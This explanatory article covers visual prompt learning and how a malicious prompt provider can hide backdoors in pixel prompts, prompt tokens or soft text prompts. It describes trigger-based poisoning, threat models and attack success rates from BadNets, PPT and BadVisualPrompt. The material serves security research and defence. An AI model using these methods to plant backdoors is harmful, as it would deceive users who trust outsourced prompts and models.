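# Visual prompt learning as a service: security risks when the prompt provider is malicious

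## How a visual prompt adapts a frozen vision model, 2018 to 2022

A visual prompt is a small set of learned values that makes a large, already trained vision model perform a new task while the model stays unchanged. In the simplest form, the values are the pixels of a noisy-looking coloured border that is added to every image before the model classifies it. Training such a border takes labelled images, computing power and some skill, and a user who lacks these may leave the work to a provider. The provider could then train the prompt to produce behaviour that the user never asked for. Since 2023, researchers have built such malicious prompts and have tried to detect or disarm them. The attacks rely on the same training procedure as harmless prompts.

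### Why reuse a model without changing it

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. It computes these scores using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with the correct labels for many images and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually do this once, at considerable expense, on a large general dataset such as ImageNet-1k, which holds about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The result is a pre-trained model. When someone later adapts it to another task, such as sorting satellite pictures or reading house numbers, it serves as the backbone of the new system.

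The most direct way to adapt a backbone is full fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on images from the new task and updates every parameter. This usually gives high accuracy, but as Jia, Tang and colleagues pointed out in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), every task then needs its own complete copy of the model. Storing these copies is manageable for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, but much less so for ViT-Huge, a vision transformer with 632 million. Across the 24 tasks in their main experiment, full fine-tuning required storing 24 times the parameters of the original backbone, while their own method required 1.18 times.

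Training also takes a lot of memory. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this memory into four parts: the parameters, the intermediate results (activations) of each run through the model, the gradients, which give the direction of change for each parameter, and the optimiser's running records. Under full fine-tuning, all four grow with the size of the backbone. Fine-tuning may also erode useful knowledge from the original training, according to the survey.

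Several methods avoid this by freezing the backbone, which means leaving all its parameters unchanged. A linear probe replaces only the final layer, training a new one on the frozen model's features. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. Visual prompting, in its original form, changes the model's input and leaves its internals unchanged.

### Adversarial reprogramming, 2018

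The idea of adapting a frozen vision model through its input began as an attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) asked whether an outsider could make someone else's classifier do a task of the outsider's choosing by controlling only the images it receives. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to cause mistakes, such as making a model label a slightly altered picture of a cat "computer". Elsayed and colleagues warned that, among other dangers, attackers could steal computing resources from public services and use those services for tasks that break the operators' ethical rules.

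Adversarial reprogramming adapts a frozen classifier by changing its input and reinterpreting its output. A small image from the new task sits in the middle of a full-size picture, and a learned pattern, called the "adversarial program", fills the space around it. A fixed table then converts the classifier's ImageNet answer into an answer for the new task. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes the goal as finding an input mapping h_in and an output mapping h_out such that G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in, where F is the function the unchanged network computes and G is the desired task.

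Elsayed and colleagues first tested whether ImageNet networks could be made to count squares. They generated images of 36 × 36 pixels containing one to ten squares, placed each in the centre of a 299 × 299 frame, and decided in advance that the first ten ImageNet classes would stand for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then trained the pixels of the surrounding frame. Accuracy across six networks ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%. With handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) in the centre, it was between 95.0% and 97.5% on test images, and with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, between 58.6% and 69.1%. The CIFAR-10 figures are moderate, but the networks had never been trained on any of these tasks.

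Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits, which destroys any resemblance to natural images, and accuracy stayed at about 97%. This suggests that the program does more than exploit shape detectors that an ImageNet network already contains. Pre-training still seems to matter. With random weights, five of the six networks fell to between 10% and 45% on ordinary digits, although the sixth, a version of ResNet-50, still reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* mentions poor scaling of the random weights as one possible reason for such failures, so it is not clear how much of the difference comes from pre-training itself.

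Reprogramming works only if the image and the program interact nonlinearly, as they do in a deep network. A linear model with weights v_x for the image x and v_θ for the program θ would output v_x·x + v_θ·θ. The second term is the same for every image, so the program could shift the output towards one class or another but could not change how the model processes the image.

Adversarial training, a common defence that mixes manipulated images into the training set, did almost nothing to prevent reprogramming. The reprogrammed network reached 97.52% accuracy on digits with adversarial training and 97.53% without it. The defence targets small changes that cause particular mistakes, whereas an adversarial program can be large and causes no mistake in the usual sense.

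### Pixel prompts, 2022

Four years later, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) used the same construction to adapt models rather than attack them, in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*. Inspired by language models, which people adapt to a task by adding a text prompt to the input, they asked whether pixels could do the same for vision. The 2018 method assumed that the new images were smaller than the backbone's input, so that the program could surround them. Bahng and colleagues instead resized every image to the full input size and added the learned values directly to it.

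"Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models" (2022) compared a square patch in a random place, a patch in a fixed place and a border, and settled on a border 30 pixels wide. The paper suggests the border works best because the object in classification tasks tends to be in the middle of the picture. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, accuracy with the fixed designs rose with prompt size up to about 70,000 values, then began to drop. Even a single-pixel prompt gave a gain of 3%.

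The results depended heavily on the backbone, and the best came with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". Over 12 datasets, it averaged 54.2% accuracy with the phrases alone and 78.2% with a pixel prompt added, compared with 83.1% for a linear probe and 86.9% for full fine-tuning. The prompt's effect varied widely between datasets. It raised accuracy from 40.0% to 96.4% on EuroSAT and from 5.1% to 88.4% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but lowered it by about a point on photographs of food and of pets. Bahng and colleagues found that the gain tended to be larger where the new images differed more from ImageNet and where they looked more like one another. The second tendency makes sense, since one prompt has to serve the whole dataset.

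Pixel prompts did much worse on three models trained only on images, with average accuracies between 25.7% and 32.6%, compared with about 72% for linear probes. Accuracy alone gave little reason to use a pixel prompt with such a backbone, but prompts had other advantages. Using a finished pixel prompt only requires submitting images to the model, not access to its internals, so the prompt can work with a model that a third party hosts. The prompt is also self-contained, so one person can train it and another can use it.

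### Prompt tokens, 2022

In the same month, Jia and colleagues published a different kind of prompt for vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, called a token. A 224 × 224 image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The model adds one classification token, then passes all the tokens through a stack of layers that update them and mix information between them. A small output layer, the head, then predicts the class from the classification token.

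Jia and colleagues inserted prompt tokens, which are trainable vectors that correspond to no part of the image. They affect the answer because the model's layers mix them with the other tokens. In the shallow version, they are added only at the first layer, which receives the sequence [x₀, P, E₀], where x₀ is the classification token, P the prompt tokens and E₀ the image tokens. In the deep version, every layer receives its own set of prompt tokens, which replaces the previous layer's output for the previous set. For ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, fifty shallow tokens contain 50 × 768 = 38,400 values. Fifty deep tokens per layer contain twelve times as many, 460,800, or about half a per cent of the model's 86 million parameters. In both versions, the trainer also fits a new head for the task.

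The deep version beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks, although it trains far fewer parameters. On five fine-grained datasets, which cover categories such as bird species, dog breeds and car models, it averaged 89.11% accuracy, compared with 88.54% for full fine-tuning. The other 19 tasks came from VTAB-1k, a benchmark that allows only 1,000 training images per task. On these, the deep version scored 78.48% to full fine-tuning's 75.88% on natural photographs, and 54.98% to 47.64% on tasks that involve geometry, such as counting objects. Full fine-tuning did better by about a percentage point on specialised images, such as medical and satellite pictures.

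Later authors have often used the two names interchangeably. Xiao and colleagues propose reserving "visual prompting" for pixels and "visual prompt tuning" for tokens. They also distinguish prompts that stay the same for every image from those that a small network generates for each image. Where a prompt enters the model matters in practice to a user who receives it from someone else, because a pixel prompt is applied to the image, whereas prompt tokens require the user or the provider to have access to the backbone's internals.

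### Training a pixel prompt

The trainer repeats the same steps many times on labelled images of the new task. The trainer resizes each image to the backbone's input size, usually 224 × 224 pixels, and adds the current prompt to it, value by value. The frozen backbone processes the sum and returns a score for each of its original classes (1,000 for an ImageNet model). The label mapping keeps the scores of the original classes that stand for classes of the new task and discards the others. A loss function then combines the remaining scores and the correct label into one number. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the prompted model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

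The computer then works backwards through the backbone to calculate how a small change in each prompt value would affect the loss, and adjusts those values to lower it. The backbone's parameters are used in the calculation but do not change. Once the loss stops falling, the trainer saves the prompt, and the same prompt is added to every new image.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, write the aim of this procedure as a single expression:

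w* = argmin E[L(f(M, w, x), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label in the new task, M is the frozen backbone and w is the visual prompt. The function f is the whole prompted model, which combines x with w, runs M on the result and applies the label mapping. L is the loss, and E denotes the average over all pairs (x, y) in the training set D. "Argmin" means the value of w that minimizes this average, and w* is that prompt. In practice, training finds a good prompt but not necessarily the best one. Since M is fixed, the prompt depends entirely on the data and the loss, so whoever controls those two controls what the prompt does.

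The backward pass also explains why prompting saves less memory than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues note that the activations of the entire backbone must stay in memory during this pass, and these typically take up the largest share. The savings vary a good deal across published measurements. *Visual Prompting Reimagined* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a pixel prompt for a large vision transformer took 35.9 gigabytes, compared with 41.5 for full fine-tuning and 9.7 for a linear probe. For a ResNet-101, the prompt took slightly more memory than full fine-tuning. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) reports a much larger saving on a different type of backbone, VMamba-B, with 12.5 gigabytes for prompting and 72.3 for full fine-tuning. A prompt is always small enough to store and send easily, but training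 one can take a lot of memory, depending on the model and the software, so a user without suitable hardware still has a reason to go to a provider.

The size of a border prompt follows from simple geometry. A border of width p on an image of height H and width W covers HW − (H − 2p)(W − 2p) pixels, which simplifies to 2p(H + W − 2p). Each pixel has C colour channels, so the prompt holds 2Cp(H + W − 2p) values. With three channels, a 30-pixel border and a 224 × 224 image, this gives

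2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840 values.

A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, roughly 367 times as many as the prompt. At four bytes per value, the prompt takes up about 280 kilobytes and the network about 102 megabytes. Although the prompt has few parameters and needs little storage, its border covers 23,280 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, or 46%.

### Three ways to map the labels

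An ImageNet model has no class for "speed limit 50", so a rule must assign one of its existing classes to stand for it. The simplest rule is a fixed mapping that ignores meaning: class 1 of the new task maps to class 1 of the old list, class 2 to class 2, and so on. Elsayed and colleagues and Bahng and colleagues both used this approach. Bahng and colleagues also showed that ignoring meaning can lower accuracy. They trained prompts to separate cats from dogs with an ImageNet ResNet-50, and accuracy was 100% when they mapped dogs to "chihuahua" and cats to a class similar to cats, but 62.5% when they swapped the two.

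Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, compared this rule with two better ones. In frequency-based mapping, the trainer runs the images of each new class through the backbone without a prompt before any training, then matches that class to the original class predicted most often. But training the prompt changes the predictions, so the best match beforehand may no longer be the best match afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed iterative mapping, which repeats the count throughout training, alternating between updating the mapping with the current prompt and updating the prompt with the current mapping. No two new classes may share an original class. The resulting pairs often make visual sense. For instance, "marigold" was matched with ImageNet's "orange", which has a similar colour and shape.

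The table gives part of the results of Chen and colleagues for a ResNet-18, in per cent of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Fixed | Frequency-based | Iterative | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (102 flowers) | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| OxfordPets (37 breeds) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
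| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 85.9 |
| SVHN (10 digits) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 65.0 |

A sensible mapping accounts for most of the jump for pets, since ImageNet has classes for many of the same breeds. Iterative mapping helps most where there are many classes, but on a ResNet-50 it did slightly worse than the frequency-based rule on three of 13 datasets. More importantly, even with the best mapping, pixel prompts remained far behind linear probes on most tasks in 2022.

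### How well prompts work now

For pixel prompts, much of that gap has since closed, largely because the mapping has become trainable. In the version that Hergenröther and Orvieto tested, each new class's score is a weighted sum of the scores of all 1,000 original classes, and the weights are trained together with the prompt. Its average accuracy over eight datasets was between 84.2% and 87.5% on eleven backbones. One VMamba model's accuracy on Flowers102 rose from 38.9% with iterative mapping to 93.7%, and in a separate test on a smaller VMamba model, most of the improvement came from the mapping. *Beyond Low-Rank* (2026), like earlier work, goes further and replaces the label mapping with a trained linear layer.

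How much a pixel prompt improves on a linear probe depends on the backbone. Across 19 datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that pixel prompts on a large vision transformer averaged 87.5% accuracy, against 85.2% for a linear probe and 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On a ResNet-101, the figures were 76.0%, 75.8% and 91.7%. Prompts can do worse when training data is scarce. On DTD, a difficult dataset of textures with 47 classes, Hergenröther and Orvieto's prompted models scored between 62% and 71%, behind LoRA on all six backbones they compared and behind linear probes on five. The prompted models had classified at least 99% of their training images correctly, a sign of overfitting.

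Prompt tokens started out more accurate and have improved more slowly. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports 91.60% on the five fine-grained datasets with a ViT-Base backbone, about two and a half points above the 2022 result of Jia and colleagues. Adding tokens does not reliably raise accuracy, because the standard method becomes unstable as the number of tokens or prompted layers grows, according to *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026). Prompt tokens outperformed full fine-tuning in early results, but not in every later comparison. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the original token method reached 86.3% on fine-grained tasks and full fine-tuning reached 91.4%. They used a larger transformer pre-trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, which may account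 for some of the reversal. Both kinds of prompt are usable today, but a user who wants the highest accuracy and has the resources to fine-tune will often do better that way.

### Backdoors: the basic terms

Security research on prompts takes its vocabulary from older work on whole models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer and receives the trained parameters. The user accepts the network if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can pass this test and still deliver a network with a backdoor, meaning that it handles ordinary inputs correctly but has hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

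The trigger is the pattern in an input that activates the backdoor. In the best-known experiment by Gu and colleagues, it was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on a traffic sign. The target class is the wrong answer that the attacker wants for inputs with the trigger, in this case "speed limit" for a stop sign. To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues poisoned the training set by copying some images, pasting the trigger onto the copies and giving them the false label. They then trained the network on the mixture of original and altered images. The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that the attacker alters this way. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, a ratio of 10% was enough.

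An attacker wants high clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and a high attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. The traffic-sign network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 90.0%, and the one with the yellow-square backdoor had 89.3%, a difference that few users would question. The backdoored network's attack success rate on stop signs was 90.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

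The user's test misses the backdoor because the test images contain no trigger. A more careful user who checked each class separately might have noticed that accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but could not have learned from that drop that the trigger was a yellow square. Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

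## Leaving prompt training to a provider: the service and what the user must trust

In the scenario Gu and colleagues described in 2017, a user outsources training and receives a complete network. A user who outsources prompt training receives much less, either a file of a few hundred kilobytes or only the answers to queries. Who holds the user's images, the prompt, the backbone and the running system determines how much harm a dishonest provider can do and how much of it the user could notice. Researchers have described four ways of dividing these up.

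| Arrangement | Images of the user's task | Prompt | Backbone | Running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider trains a prompt and returns it | User and provider | User and provider | Publicly available | User |
| A provider trains a prompt and hosts the model | User and provider | Provider | Provider; the user may have supplied it | Provider |
| A developer sells prompts to a model host | The developer trains on its own images; the host receives the user's queries | Developer and host | Host | Host |
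| The user downloads a ready-made module | User only | Anyone who downloads it | Publicly available | User |

### A prompt trained to order

Huang and colleagues call the simplest arrangement Visual Prompt as a Service. The user sends the provider a limited set of labelled images from the new task, and the provider trains a pixel prompt on them and sends it back. The user then adds the prompt to new images and runs them through a backbone that anyone can download. The prompt works properly only with the right backbone and label mapping, so the user normally has to follow the provider's instructions on both.

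A threat model describes who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is the provider. It wants a high attack success rate and enough accuracy on clean inputs that the user accepts the prompt. It knows the task well because the user supplies the data. It controls the entire training process and chooses the shape and position of the prompt, but it does not control the backbone, which both sides can obtain independently.

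After delivering the file, the provider has no further control over the system. To exploit a backdoor, the provider or an accomplice must later submit an image containing the trigger to the user's model. This is easy if the model runs on a website that accepts public uploads, but hard if a laboratory uses it to classify its own microscope slides, because the laboratory controls what it photographs.

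The user can inspect everything the provider sends and test it for as long as necessary without the provider knowing. As with the traffic-sign network, however, measuring clean accuracy would not reveal a backdoor. The user also cannot search the training data for altered pictures, because the provider keeps the data and sends only the prompt. A person cannot learn much by looking at the prompt either. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* describes learned text prompts as "not immediately interpretable", and the colour values of a pixel prompt are no easier to read. Software can examine a prompt more systematically, but Huang and colleagues argue that a user with the resources for some of these checks would not have needed the service.

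Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *BADBONE* that a backdoor in a prompt affects only that prompt, so a user who becomes suspicious can escape it by switching to another. They therefore attack the backbone instead, with a malicious supplier distributing one that becomes dangerous once the user trains a prompt for it. So the user also needs a trustworthy source for the backbone, and a link from the prompt provider may not be one.

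### A prompt that never leaves the provider

In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) consider a cloud company that trains prompt tokens and runs the prompted model itself. The user hands over the dataset, and sometimes the pre-trained backbone, and gets access to an API that lets the user's software send images and receive predictions. The provider keeps the prompt and controls every part of the model. The only thing it does not control under this threat model is which images the user submits.

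Learned prompts suit this kind of hosting because they are small. Google Research notes that a server can attach a different learned prompt to each input, so one copy of a language model can serve many tasks at once. This flexibility would also help a dishonest host. A single prompt token for ViT-Base takes up about three kilobytes, and the host can add or remove it between queries. SWARM, an attack by Yang, Bai and colleagues, uses such a token to switch a backdoor on. The host could therefore leave the token out while a user tests the service and add it afterwards.

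They assume that the user may try to detect or remove a backdoor before relying on the service. But an ordinary API returns only predictions, so the user cannot apply methods that need the parameters, the prompt or the model's internal activations unless the provider cooperates. The user can still check for a general fall in accuracy by mixing labelled images with ordinary queries at irregular intervals.

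A provider with this much control does not need a backdoor in the prompt, since ordinary software on its server could look for the trigger and replace the model's answer. The user of a hosted model is therefore exposed whether or not any particular attack on prompts works. A malicious prompt could still help an attacker avoid detection, because an auditor who reads the server's code would see an instruction that overwrites predictions, whereas a malicious prompt token is just one more vector of numbers. It could also be useful to an employee who can change the prompt files but not the code.

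### A developer, a host and a customer

*Are You Copying My Prompt?* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a market with more parties. A developer buys access to a pre-trained model, uses it to train prompts on its own data, and sells or licenses them to the company that hosts the model. The host builds up a library of prompts. When a customer sends a query through the public API, the host picks a suitable prompt, combines it with the query and returns the result.

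The customer supplies only the pictures to be classified, not training images, but has to trust two organisations and may not know the name of one of them. A malicious developer could sell the host a prompt with a backdoor, and the backdoor would affect every customer whose queries the host matched with that prompt. The developer would see none of the queries and could not alter the prompt after the sale. A malicious host would have the same powers as a cloud company that trains its own prompts.

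Only the host can examine the prompts directly. It has the backbone and the computing power for thorough testing, though it may lack labelled images of the developer's task. Ren and colleagues address a different kind of dishonesty, in which the host copies prompts without permission. Their method, WVPrompt, hides an ownership mark in the prompt that works like a backdoor. To check for it, the developer submits images with a secret trigger and looks for the expected wrong answer. Such marks complicate inspection, because a host that found this response in a purchased prompt would not know at once whether the developer had put it there to detect copying or to deceive customers.

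### A module from a public platform

A user can also download a finished module instead of using a training service. The module may be a prompt or something larger, such as a small network (a generator) that produces prompt tokens for each image. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) tests a backdoor in a module of this kind. The uploader never sees the user's images, and the user runs the whole system and can test every part of it. But the module was trained by a stranger on unknown data, for a task that may only resemble the user's own.

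The clearest precedent comes from language models. In *PPT* (2022), Du, Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a poisoned text prompt to a public site such as GitHub. The prompt is a "soft prompt", a sequence of learned vectors rather than instructions in ordinary words, and it works much as prompt tokens do in a vision transformer. Du and colleagues saw an opening for attackers in OpenPrompt, a programming framework that lets users load prompts trained by third parties.

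In Du and colleagues' experiments, the language model filled in a blank after each text, and a fixed table translated the word it chose into a class, such as "great" into "positive". This table serves as the label mapping. They poisoned some of the training texts by inserting a rare word, "cf", as the trigger, then trained 20 vectors on the altered and unaltered texts together. One part of the loss penalized wrong answers on ordinary texts, and the other penalized failure to produce the target word on texts that contained the trigger.

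The attack success rate was above 99% in all 24 combinations of eight text datasets and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5). On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the rate for BERT rose from 10.5% with a clean prompt to 100% with the poisoned one, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90.7% to 90.5%. With BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy never fell by much more than one percentage point.

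T5 did worse on two sentence-pair tasks, where its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4% and from 76.5% to 70.8%. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile on tasks of this type. To notice even an eleven-point loss, a user needs an honest prompt's accuracy for comparison, which someone who has just downloaded the only prompt available for a task doesn't have.

An uploader usually knows less about its victims than a provider that has received their data. Du and colleagues consider three cases. The attacker may have the user's exact dataset, which is realistic when the user works with public data. It may have other data from the same field, such as a different collection of film reviews, or only data from an unrelated field, such as film reviews when the user wants to detect spam. They expect a prompt trained on other data from the same field to do its ordinary task less well. A user who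 measures clean accuracy may therefore reject a poorly matched malicious prompt, but would not catch a well-matched one this way.

Huang and colleagues also cite BadPrompt, another 2022 attack on learned text prompts. Yang, Bai and colleagues argue that such attacks do not apply directly to visual prompts, because text is made of discrete units and visual prompts are continuous. This difference is smaller for soft text prompts, which are also continuous vectors, but the triggers still differ. Unlike a word, a pattern of pixels can be faint, and it can lie underneath the prompt or far away from it.

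### Poor prompts and misused images

A dishonest provider could also harm a user more simply, by keeping the uploaded images, training other products on them or selling them. This risk is greatest when the provider trains a prompt to order or hosts the model, because the user must then hand over task data. A host also keeps receiving new images for as long as the user needs predictions. Testing the prompt would not reveal that the provider had kept the images.

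A provider could also deliver a prompt that is worse than it should be, perhaps to save computing time or to sell a better version later. Unlike a backdoor, poor accuracy shows up on ordinary test images, but it is hard to know what accuracy a good prompt would have achieved. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a better label mapping more than doubled accuracy on flower pictures, and a user who received the worse prompt might well have blamed the task for the low accuracy.

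A linear probe trained on the same images would give the user a useful comparison, and it can take much less memory to train than a pixel prompt. But a user who can train a probe and finds that it does better than the prompt may use it instead and cancel the service.

Huang and colleagues studied only backdoors and left other vulnerabilities to later work. Ren and colleagues later studied unauthorised copying of prompts, and they mention earlier research on attacks that extract private information from a finished visual prompt, including whether a particular image was in the training set. Such leaks can harm a user even when the provider is honest, for instance if the user trains a prompt on confidential pictures and then shares it. The threat models in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, *Are You Copying My Prompt?* and *BADBONE* do not include a provider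 misusing uploaded images or deliberately supplying a poor prompt.

### Do companies sell learned prompts?

Researchers disagree on how far this market has developed. Ren and colleagues write that visual prompting as a service has grown rapidly, but they name no company when describing how it works. Huang and colleagues more cautiously call it promising, by analogy with language models. Their two examples are Phraser, a tool that helps people write prompts, and OpenPrompt, an open-source framework, so neither is a company that trains prompts for customers.

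Yang, Wen and colleagues make the strongest claim, stating that prompt learning "is being commercially deployed". They name Landing AI and Amazon, citing Landing AI's home page and a post on an Amazon blog. Both companies use the term "visual prompt", but mean something different by it.

At LandingAI, which sells computer vision software, a visual prompt is a mark that a person makes on a picture. According to *Visual Prompting*, LandingAI's guide to the feature, the customer uploads up to 25 images and brushes over small areas of at least two classes, such as "bird" and "background". The model then predicts a class for every pixel, and the customer adds more marks where the result is wrong. LandingAI's *What is Visual Prompting?* (2023) gives the same definition and reports that one customer got useful results in detecting cells within ten minutes. The company also reviewed 40 projects and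 found that the method alone could solve 10% of them, or 68% with simple processing of the output.

LandingAI says the technology is based on a large pre-trained vision transformer. The marks evidently serve as training data, since the company writes that the model learns from each labelled pixel. The guide does not specify which values the system adjusts. They could include a learned prompt, but customers neither order nor receive one.

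The product resembles a hosted prompt service in other respects. Customers upload their images to LandingAI's platform and deploy the finished model in the cloud. The beta version does not support LandingEdge or Docker, two of the company's other deployment options. LandingAI also provides no accuracy figures for these models, because customers label too little of each image to calculate them in the usual way. Customers therefore have to trust LandingAI as they would any company that hosts a model, but this dependence does not come from a learned prompt.

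AWS's post *Foundational vision models and visual prompt engineering for autonomous driving applications* is a demonstration. Its visual prompts are points, boxes, outlines and masks that mark the object in a picture for Meta's Segment Anything Model to trace. The engineers tried points and boxes on street scenes from a driving dataset, with mixed results. When they drew a box around one car, the smallest version of the model produced nothing usable. They later fine-tuned the model itself on 500 images, the step that learned prompts are meant to avoid. Box Prompting, a feature from the computer vision company Roboflow, also relies on boxes drawn on images. These products show that customers want quick ways to adapt vision models, but they are not evidence of a trade in learned prompts.

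Learned prompts are available to download. On GitCode, a public platform, xujiashuai's *ViT-B/16 Vision Efficient Tuning* offers a vision transformer that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes using ten prompt tokens in each of its twelve layers, a total of 92,160 learned values. The model's identifier begins with a different name, "iic", which suggests that the uploader adapted somebody else's model. If so, a user who downloads it has to trust both parties. As part of the evaluation, the uploader compared the model's outputs on two types of processor. This is a reasonable check that the adaptation worked, but it could not expose a backdoor, because a backdoor would behave the same on both.

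There is no reason to think this particular module is malicious. The evidence that such a module could be dangerous comes from laboratory experiments in which Du and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yang, Bai and colleagues planted backdoors themselves to measure the effect. Their success rates indicate what a dishonest provider could achieve, but don't measure how many have tried.

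## The first backdoor hidden in a pixel prompt, 2023

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether a pixel prompt could hold a backdoor, using an attack they named BadVisualPrompt. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had stored a backdoor in a network's parameters, but a prompt provider cannot alter the backbone and controls only the colour values of a border. Those values already have to make an ImageNet model recognise satellite pictures or house numbers, so it was not obvious that they could also hold a backdoor.

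They left prompt tokens out of the study because they treat tokens as extra parameters of the model, which they assume the user audits. Their attacker controls the training and decides the prompt's shape and its position on the image, and the position turned out to matter a good deal.

### How the provider plants the backdoor

The provider poisons a random share of the user's labelled images, as Gu and colleagues did, by adding a trigger to a copy of each image and labelling the copy with the target class t. The trigger is a small patch of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner. The altered copies form a set called D_poison, and the originals stay in the user's set, D_clean. Yang, Wen and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so a poisoning ratio of 5% means 2,500 altered copies.

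The provider then trains one prompt on both sets:

w_b = argmin { E_clean[L(f(M, w, x), y)] + λ · E_poison[L(f(M, w, x_poison), t)] }

The first term is the ordinary training objective. The second is the average loss on the altered copies, with the target class counted as the right answer. The positive weight λ balances the two, and a larger λ favours the attack at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

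In an invented example, an honest prompt has an average loss of 1.25 on clean images and gives the target class a probability of 10% on images with the trigger, which is a loss of 2.30. A backdoored prompt has a slightly higher loss on clean images, 1.27, but gives the target class a probability of 99% on images with the trigger, a loss of 0.01. With λ = 1, the totals are 3.55 and 1.28, so training strongly favours the backdoored prompt. It would still do so with λ as low as 0.01. The provider needs a large λ only if the prompt cannot learn the trigger without losing much of its performance on clean images.

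Huang and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments. Each term is an average over its own set, so this value gives the small poisoned set the same total weight as the full clean set. As written, the formula makes one altered image count as much as 20 ordinary ones at a poisoning ratio of 5%, which may partly explain why so few altered images are enough.

The trigger is one sixteenth of the image's width and height, or 2 × 2 pixels on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. When the user enlarges the image to 224 × 224, the trigger grows to 14 × 14 and lies entirely within the prompt's 30-pixel border. The user's software adds the border's values to the image, so the backbone receives the sum of trigger and prompt in the trigger's corner.

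### Results on four backbones

Huang and colleagues attacked prompts for three tasks with ten classes each: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) and house numbers (SVHN). They used four backbones. ResNet-50 and BiT-M share an architecture, but ResNet-50 was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and BiT-M on 14 million. The other two were CLIP and a ResNeXt, a larger convolutional network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. The three image-only models used the fixed label mapping, while CLIP used a text phrase for each class.

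In the main version of the attack, the provider poisons 5% of the training images and aims for a single wrong class, such as "automobile" on CIFAR-10. In a harder version, the same prompt holds three backdoors. A trigger at the bottom left, centre or right of the image leads to a different wrong class, and the provider poisons 2% of the images for each. The table gives the results in per cent, and the accuracy figures for the backdoored prompt come from the version with one target.

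| Backbone | Dataset | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success, one target | Attack success, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 54.99 | 54.75 | 99.94 | 96.19 |
| ResNet-50 | EuroSAT | 79.63 | 79.33 | 99.59 | 78.47 |
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 60.95 | 59.91 | 100.00 | 99.22 |
| BiT-M | CIFAR-10 | 61.91 | 62.45 | 100.00 | 99.96 |
| BiT-M | EuroSAT | 85.72 | 86.22 | 100.00 | 99.40 |
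| BiT-M | SVHN | 69.43 | 70.99 | 100.00 | 99.86 |
| Instagram ResNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 64.22 | 63.07 | 99.50 | 96.84 |
| Instagram ResNeXt | EuroSAT | 84.96 | 85.96 | 99.94 | 95.33 |
| Instagram ResNeXt | SVHN | 72.02 | 68.80 | 99.90 | 98.77 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 92.94 | 92.95 | 99.99 | 99.80 |
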